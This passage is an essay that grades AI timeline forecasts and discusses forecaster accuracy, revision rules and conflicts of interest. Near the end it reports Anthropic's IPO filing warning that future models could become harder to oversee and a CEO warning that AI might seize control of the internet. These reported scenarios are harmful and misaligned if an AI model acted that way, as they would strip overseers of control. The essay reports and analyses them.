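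Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 is easier to settle. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions, marks it as missed. No system available in 2025 was better than the best people across intellectual work in general, although "smarter" has no agreed test and AI could already beat any person at some tasks.

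Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, offered Musk a million-dollar bet against this prediction in 2024. Musk didn't accept the bet, which Marcus would have won. At the start of 2025, Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would be endlessly hyped but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Both predictions held up reasonably well, although coding agents became a larger exception than many sceptics expected.

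Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions, and by October AI had apparently solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians are still checking the prize solution, and this could take years. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If the solution is correct, his Brier score on that question is 0.86.

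| Who | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Wrong |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Wrong on the date, close on the direction |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
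| Marcus | Agents stay unreliable in 2025 outside narrow uses | Mostly right |
| Marcus | Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is fantasy | Probably wrong |

Altman's claim is in dispute because graders apply different standards. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar prediction in *AI 2027*, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", to be fairly accurate. Whether a coding agent that works on its own for an hour has joined the workforce depends on the definition, which neither Altman nor *AI 2027* gave in advance.

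Marcus has an advantage in this table, since predicting that something dramatic won't happen within a year is usually safe. A sceptic earns much credit only by predicting a failure that well-informed people doubted, as Marcus did when he challenged Musk.

For the same reason, overall hit rates are hard to compare. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. AI Forecast Ledger finds that one in five of its settled predictions came true. The State of AI Report designs its predictions to be gradable within a year, while AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" claims its owner could find. Neither attaches probabilities to the predictions, so a reader can't tell how bold they were or whether 48% is a good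 result.

### When forecasters change their dates

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but readers often treat any revision as an admission of failure. Kokotajlo has received more of this criticism than anyone else, partly because people confuse the events his dates refer to.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (median) |
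| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The dates in the last column go from 2028 to 2029 and back to 2028, but the first is for AGI and the next three are for the automation of programming, which the forecaster expects to come first. When he put the automation of programming in late 2029, his date for AGI must have become later by well over a year. In 2026 he brought forward his dates for both of the later milestones.

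*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still used the stricter definition of the Automated Coder, but by April 2026 the AI Futures Project had switched to the easier one. Some of the 18-month change between the second and third rows may therefore come from the change in definition.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, proposes a way to judge revisions without waiting for the outcome. It starts from the idea that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational forecaster's next revision. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to raise their probability should raise it today. Zvi's complaint that the group's November revision was overdue is an informal version of this test.

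Augenblick and Rabin then derive a rule about the size of the revisions. Let $p_0$ be the first probability that a forecaster gives to some event and $p_T$ the last. Their uncertainty at any time is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It is also the Brier score that a well-calibrated forecaster expects. For a rational forecaster,

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right].$$

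If someone updates their probabilities correctly, the expected movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone whose probabilities usually move more than this is overreacting to news, and someone whose probabilities usually move less is too stubborn.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, so it doesn't apply directly to median dates. Median dates also tend to drift later as time passes without the event happening, even if the forecaster is perfectly rational. To test Kokotajlo's forecasts, take the event "an Automated Coder arrives before 2029". His medians imply a probability below 50% in early 2026 and above 50% in April and August. Suppose the three probabilities were 40%, 55% and 65%, which are invented numbers that fit the medians.

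The movement is 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. Uncertainty fell by 0.0125, from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. His probabilities therefore moved 2.6 times as much as the rule allows on average, and both revisions went in the same direction.

This looks like overreaction, but one series is weak evidence because the rule holds only on average. In another forecast, made in August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a chance of less than 4% to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If that chance is treated as exactly 4%, the uncertainty is 0.0384, and it falls to zero once the outcome is known. If the event happens, the probability jumps to 100%, and the movement is 0.96² = 0.9216, or 24 times the fall in uncertainty. If it doesn't happen, the movement is 0.04² = 0.0016, a twenty-fourth of the fall. Even a perfectly rational forecaster would therefore seem to overreact in the first case and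 underreact in the second. The average of the two movements, weighted by their chances, is 0.04 × 0.9216 + 0.96 × 0.0016 = 0.0384, which equals the fall in uncertainty, as the rule requires.

If METR's estimate is right, that forecast also has a Brier score of at least 0.92. An event with a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25, so the outcome doesn't prove that the model is faulty, but it is a reason to look for a fault, as Lifland and colleagues did.

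A proper test would need many series of probabilities on unrelated questions. The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project can't provide these, because they revise their views together in response to the same reports. Uncertainty about the date can also rise for good reasons. According to a reply to a reader on the project's blog, it should fall on average as data come in, but evidence of slower progress could increase it by spreading the probability over more of the distant years.

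### The limits of a track record

Few AI forecasters have enough settled predictions for anyone to judge their calibration. Suppose someone gives ten events an 80% chance each and only six happen. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time, even if the events were independent. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had five settled predictions from several people.

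Many apparent successes are not yet settled. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fall behind), two open and two too early to grade. The three "on track" predictions could still fail, and the scorecard usefully lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Companies could make such grading easier by also predicting intermediate steps. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 but regretted that the company had not included such steps, which outsiders could have scored by now.

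Predictions about AI also tend to succeed or fail together. If models keep improving quickly, benchmark scores, revenue and investment in data centres all rise. For $n$ predictions whose results have an average correlation of $r$, the equivalent number of independent predictions is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If the 15 predictions in *AI 2027* have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent predictions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a long list of correct predictions can easily reflect a single correct guess about the speed of progress.

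People remember successful forecasts more than failed ones. If 200 people each publish a story about the next five years, and each story has a 2% chance of looking impressive afterwards, about four will, and those are the ones people will share. "What 2026 Looks Like" is accurate enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of it, but readers in 2025 were discussing it because it had done well. Lists of famous blunders have the opposite bias, because a chief executive's failed boast is more entertaining than a cautious forecast that came true.

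The most serious limit is that forecasters who are right about the next year or two may still be wrong about AGI. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other contributors to *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast did. Little that happened in 2025 could show who was right, because both expected steady improvement that year and disagreed about later obstacles. Marcus and *AI 2027* made nearly the same prediction for 2025, that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and both get credit for it. They disagree about whether AI that automates research will quickly lead to superintelligence. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that another year of data would probably still not be enough to tell with much confidence whether this would begin in 2027.

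## Which kinds of forecaster have been accurate

Few individual forecasters have a long enough record to judge, so researchers have compared groups, such as AI specialists, skilled generalists, members of the public and, more recently, AI systems.

### What makes someone an expert

Geoffrey Hinton was a leading authority on neural networks when he predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But his prediction was also about hospitals, which were outside his expertise. Most predictions about AI require more than one kind of expertise.

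Even the right kind of expert may have poor intuitions about the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarised research on this by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Experts do well when similar problems recur in regular patterns and they quickly learn whether they were right, but badly on one-off problems whose answers arrive late or never. Weather forecasters have both advantages, since tomorrow resembles many earlier days and they learn the next day whether it rained.

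People who predict next year's benchmark scores have a trend to follow and find out within months how accurate they were. Someone who predicts AGI in 2045 may have to wait decades to find out. An AI researcher can therefore be good at predicting benchmark scores but no better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest partial remedies. Experts can break the problem into parts, practise on related questions that resolve soon, or turn their criteria into a formula, because simple formulas often beat the judgement of the experts who designed them. The AI Futures Project has tried all of these. However, the evidence for such formulas comes from comparing their predictions with outcomes, and there is no outcome yet for AGI.

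The paper also distinguishes progress that needs only hard work and money from progress that needs a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long a large engineering project will take if they aren't running it. Nobody can say when someone will have a new idea, so mathematicians seldom predict when a famous conjecture will be proved. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to AGI assumes that the remaining progress needs only hard work and money. AI researchers are better placed than most to judge that assumption, but they disagree about it.

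### A misread spreadsheet

The best-known evidence against AI experts' accuracy comes from the same paper. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the author had given a range. A survey of many researchers counted as one prediction, as did a journalist's guess.

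Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 of the predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and 13 of the non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years away. The two groups' predictions looked so alike that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster is an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently instead used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups because they had explained some of their predictions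 and not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong made a new comparison by occupation.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now differ a great deal, although each contains few predictions. But the table shows how optimistic each group was, not how accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names two likely sources of bias towards early dates: people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose a career working on it, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

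Some of the original findings hold despite the error. Predictions labelled as expert were commonly fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong whatever the right date is. The data also contradicted a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Among the 55 predictions for which the team could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

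The paper also found the same tendency to pick dates about 20 years away among 15 predictions that had already failed. This is only weak evidence that newer predictions will fail too, because the list of failures necessarily leaves out the longest forecasts. For example, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years ahead.

The preference for dates about 20 years away may have persisted in surveys of researchers. The 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 24 years ahead, and the 2042 date from December 2024 was 18 years ahead. A date that stays about two decades away is a reason to be a little suspicious, though it doesn't make either forecast wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasts don't fit the pattern, since they are one to a few years ahead.

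### Specialists against superforecasters

A fairer way to compare specialists with generalists is to ask both the same questions and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, because they also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

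By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the correct answer on four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
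| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

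The specialists' better result on AI could come from knowledge or from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. The climate questions suggest that the tendency played some part. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, specialists expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

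Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

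The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Someone who correctly expected AI to do well at mathematics might think extinction likely or very unlikely. This weakens the common argument that AGI forecasters deserve trust because they were right about recent progress.

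More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

The institute now surveys experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also supplied the AGI dates of 2050 and 2047 discussed earlier. The panel's median combines forecasts from AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, quotes the institute's summary of the February 2026 round, in which the panel expected AI systems to surpass top human forecasters "within the next few years". By July the institute was reporting that AI systems had probably matched those forecasters on its own test. This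 falls short of surpassing them, but the panel's expectation may still prove accurate.

A later forecast looks like a clearer miss. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

### What insiders know

People who work at AI companies see new models months before the public does. They know which experiments failed, how much computing power the next model will use and how much work their coworkers already hand over to AI. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track the last of these, and that outsiders who rely on indirect signs would be far less reliable.

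METR's work at Anthropic supports them, since its estimate of the speed-up drew on unreleased models that outsiders could not test.

Insiders' advantage is probably greatest for forecasts of the next few months. A researcher who has tested an unreleased model can predict the next public benchmark scores quite well, because some of those scores already exist. That researcher knows much less about whether AI will automate a whole company's research, and hardly more than anyone else about how fast hospitals or courts will adopt AI. Even near-term forecasts can go wrong when they extend beyond the company, as Amodei's prediction about code did if read in the most natural way.

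Outsiders also can't tell an informed hint from a hunch. An employee who writes that recent results are alarming may have seen a striking experiment or may simply share the mood of the office. Confidentiality usually prevents employees from saying which, and many own shares in the company. An employee can partly solve this problem by publishing a dated prediction of how the next public model will score on a named benchmark. Readers could check it after the release without learning anything confidential. A few years of such predictions would show whether inside access makes people more accurate.

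Insiders also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. After hearing from one insider, it therefore helps to find out what others at the company think.

### Forecasters who read one another

Many of the people who publish short timelines know one another. For example, Kokotajlo and Cotra both gave feedback on the RAND report that assesses their work, and Cotra now works at METR. They read the same forums and revise their forecasts after the same events. Their discussions are well informed as a result, but agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten forecasters who don't know one another.

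The earlier formula for correlated predictions also applies to correlated forecasters. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If each is typically wrong by four years, the average of their ten forecasts would typically be wrong by 3.2 years, compared with 1.3 years if their errors were unrelated. Averaging a thousand forecasts would still leave an error of 3.1 years. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real correlation among AI forecasters.

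Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are at best partly independent of one another, because someone who answers a survey or enters a probability on Metaculus may have just read *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates in all three as stronger evidence because they consider the methods independent.

Superforecasters can share mistakes too. In 2022 they underestimated AI on all four questions in the table, and averaging their answers could not remove an error most of them made. Many sceptics of rapid progress also read and cite one another. A reader learns more when people from different circles agree, or when someone changes their mind and disagrees with most of their own group.

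In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers how seriously outsiders should take people in AI safety and in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, two overlapping communities with a long interest in AI risk. Many of them expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, superintelligence to follow quickly, and the world to change radically soon afterwards.

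Williams separates the direction of these claims from their speed and scale. He sympathises with sceptics who expect slower and more uneven change, because extraordinary events are rare and claims about them need strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't count against the direction. AI may still take over much of AI research, even if that research speeds up less than the community expects. He also finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the community might be right, and governments should plan for that possibility.

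Williams's reasons for taking the community seriously include the number of well-informed people who hold these views, their forecasting record and the trends in AI capabilities. The trends are the best reason, since anyone can examine them without trusting the people who cite them. The number of believers counts for less if many of them persuaded one another. The forecasting record is real, but Williams illustrates it with the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Both concern what AI could do within a few years rather than what happens after it automates research.

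Williams's distinction helps in deciding how far to defer. The community has predicted the direction of AI progress better than many of its critics have, and an outsider without a specific counterargument should probably defer to it on that. Its members disagree by years about dates, so someone who defers to them still has to choose between Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose median forecasts for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart in August 2026.

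### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems are usually ordinary language models with extra software that searches for information, breaks the question into parts and combines several answers. They are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

Claims of this kind used to rest mainly on developers' tests of models on events that had already happened. The models might have seen the answers in their training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tests up to May 2026, gave this as a reason to doubt such results and noted that a team of top human forecasters had won every live comparison on the site. The gap has since nearly closed. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well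 within what chance could produce, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI system.

Other tests have had similar results. On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its benchmark, which mixes questions from prediction platforms with questions about statistics such as economic indicators.

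The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to these estimates, comparing the benchmark to a race that the humans left two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts that AI could replace, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

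The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another problem with questions from prediction platforms, where forecasters receive the current market price. Among forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A system can therefore rank very high by repeating the market price, so a high rank is little evidence of how it would do on a question that no market has priced.

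Forecasts of AGI look much further ahead than these tests do. The questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months. Even human superforecasters have shown their advantage mainly over months. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, told the reporter that he thought people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

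Until their outcomes are known, long-range forecasts can only be compared with one another. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), two AI systems gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts agree closely, but all three could be wrong for the same reason. One of the AI systems called halving the rate extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its answer depends on a forecast of AI progress that it did not explain.

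Governments often need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend organising AI forecasts around such questions, because a bare probability doesn't tell officials whether their decision would change it. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

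A good conditional forecast can also mislead readers about causes. If a government is likely to restrict AI development only after a serious accident, restrictions would predict public alarm even if they did not cause it. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. They can't do this with AI policy, so they would still need evidence that a system's skill in the game carries over to policy.

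Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. They learn from text that people wrote and search the same news and forums as human forecasters, so they may pick up the same assumptions. If so, adding an AI forecast to several human ones would make the average look better supported without making it much more accurate.

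## The authors' interests

A forecaster who knows the field well and has a good record can still gain more from one answer than from another. This is a conflict of interest, and it can distort even an honest author's forecast. Most timelines depend on guessed inputs. If a forecast multiplies five of them together, raising each by 10% raises the result by about 60%, though each guess still looks reasonable.

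### Kinds of stake

Founders of AI companies have the most money at stake. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Reuters calculated that Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which added about $25 billion to the founders' wealth on paper. Few forecasters gain as much as Amodei when investors believe AI will soon match Nobel laureates.

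Skeptics can also own equity in companies that benefit from their views. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models. He gains if investors share his view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence.

Traders, unlike founders who hold shares in their companies, can profit from a fall in prices and sell within days. The Citrini essay's co-author held short positions (bets that prices will fall), and Aschenbrenner, who predicted AGI by 2027, runs an investment fund.

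Other forecasters sell advice. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cited an estimate from IDC, a market research firm with many customers in the technology industry. IDC put the total economic impact of AI through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, about a fifth of one year's world output. Anthropic, which was selling shares, told investors that this estimate was probably too low.

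Safety organisations depend on grants. RAND funded its report on AGI forecasting from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and says that donors do not influence its findings. Sarma and colleagues, who work at RAND, recommend that governments and philanthropists spend more on independent testing of AI, and they list RAND among the organisations that do it. RAND would therefore benefit from the recommendation, though it may well be right.

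In a more serious case, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

Writers have books and newsletters to sell. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk for *Hyperscale*, a new book by the technology critic Paris Marx. Marx has called stories of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sold a book with the opposite message in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both books would be harder to sell if their authors changed their minds.

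Finally, authors have a stake in their standing among their peers. At Marx's talk, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction have so little contact with people who protest against data centres, and the audience laughed. Someone in that room would have lost respect by taking extinction seriously, as someone at many AI safety organisations would by dismissing it. This pressure is hard to document, and people seldom list it when they declare their interests.

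### What happened to stock analysts

The best measurements of how interests affect forecasts come from finance, where thousands of analysts make similar predictions and learn the results within months. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), banks called underwriters organise the sale. These banks also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy.

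Roni Michaely and Kent Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) compared "buy" recommendations from underwriters' analysts with those from other brokers, for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters recommended did about 5% worse than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other brokers recommended did about 13% better.

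A difference in analysts' skill is an unlikely explanation, because most of the brokers also did worse when they recommended their own clients than when they recommended other companies. Sincere enthusiasm is harder to rule out, because a bank that thinks highly of a company is more likely to underwrite it. Either way, investors who followed the conflicted advice did worse.

In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik tracked the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000, recording who moved to a more prestigious firm and who moved to a less prestigious one. Accurate analysts had better careers. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose earnings forecasts were usually above the average forecast were more likely to move up. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies their employer had underwritten,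 and for analysts in general during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Hong and Kubik's result may be the more relevant one for AI, since it doesn't require a forecaster to own anything. If employers, donors or readers reward a particular outlook, people who sincerely hold it will become more prominent. For example, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after he published a forecast of rapid progress.

The bias may be smaller today, because these studies are old and in 2003 ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over biased research and agreed to keep their analysts apart from their bankers. But stock analysts showed this bias even though anyone could compare their forecasts with company results a few months later, and AGI forecasts can't be checked that way. The old conflict also applies to AI directly. The banks that underwrote Anthropic's IPO, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan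 Stanley, will earn a $550 million fee, and their analysts have to assume something about AI progress to forecast Anthropic's revenue.

No study of comparable quality seems to exist for AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the median expert on its panel expected significantly slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did. Money could explain the gap, but so could the leaders' knowledge of unreleased models, or self-selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start an AI company. A better study would follow the same people as they join and leave AI companies, much as Michaely and Womack compared each broker with itself. Kokotajlo's case would count against a simple financial explanation, since he expected rapid progress both before he joined OpenAI and after he left.

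There is better evidence on claims about existing models. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. If companies present current systems this favourably when others can test them, readers should expect at least as much optimism about systems that don't exist yet.

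### Are Anthropic's warnings advertising?

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June 2026. Days later it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) connected this to a long-standing accusation that the company uses "doom marketing", promoting its products by describing how dangerous they are.

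The accusation is plausible. In September Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six to 12 months. A customer may conclude that a company working on such technology makes very good products. Anthropic also markets the safety of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) describes Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, says the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

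Amodei has said his concerns are genuine. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on the future. His defenders can add that warnings are a strange way to advertise, because they encourage governments to regulate the product or halt its development. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any company's AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. A company interested only in sales would have good reason not to encourage that backlash or regulation.

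How much Anthropic risks depends on what it has promised. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the offering document that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A slowdown on those terms would cost Anthropic some revenue but would also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

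Investors also have a reason to ignore the worst warnings. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) observes that shareholders will profit if the fears are overblown, and that nothing will matter to them if the fears are right. Human extinction would make Anthropic's shares and government bonds equally worthless, so the chance of it is no reason to prefer the bonds. A prediction of extinction therefore does little damage to the share price, while a prediction that regulators will stop Anthropic from training new models would do much more, because the bonds would keep their value.

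Sincere warnings can still be good for business. Outsiders can't tell which motive matters more to Amodei, but they can judge his forecast of six to 12 months without knowing, by asking what evidence supports it, as they should with an anonymous forecast.

### What Anthropic told investors about future AI

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Anthropic's public version, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks.

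The claims that reporters picked out are large but undated. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft in which Anthropic argued that AI could change the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic also told investors that models in the near future could substantially automate AI development and become harder to oversee.

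A later amendment went further. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic expected it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, although no current model had crossed it. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't always noticed such accelerations promptly, and said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

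Anthropic uses the same forecast both to attract investors and to warn them. In Mowshowitz's reading, AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, similarly said that the company wants money for a race to more autonomous AI while accepting that its safety work could fall behind.

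Reporters treated the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing as extraordinary. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning extinction only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the filing counts somewhat against the theory that the company uses fear as advertising, because an IPO would be an obvious place to do that. But lawyers strongly influence such filings, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

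### What the law makes forecasters disclose

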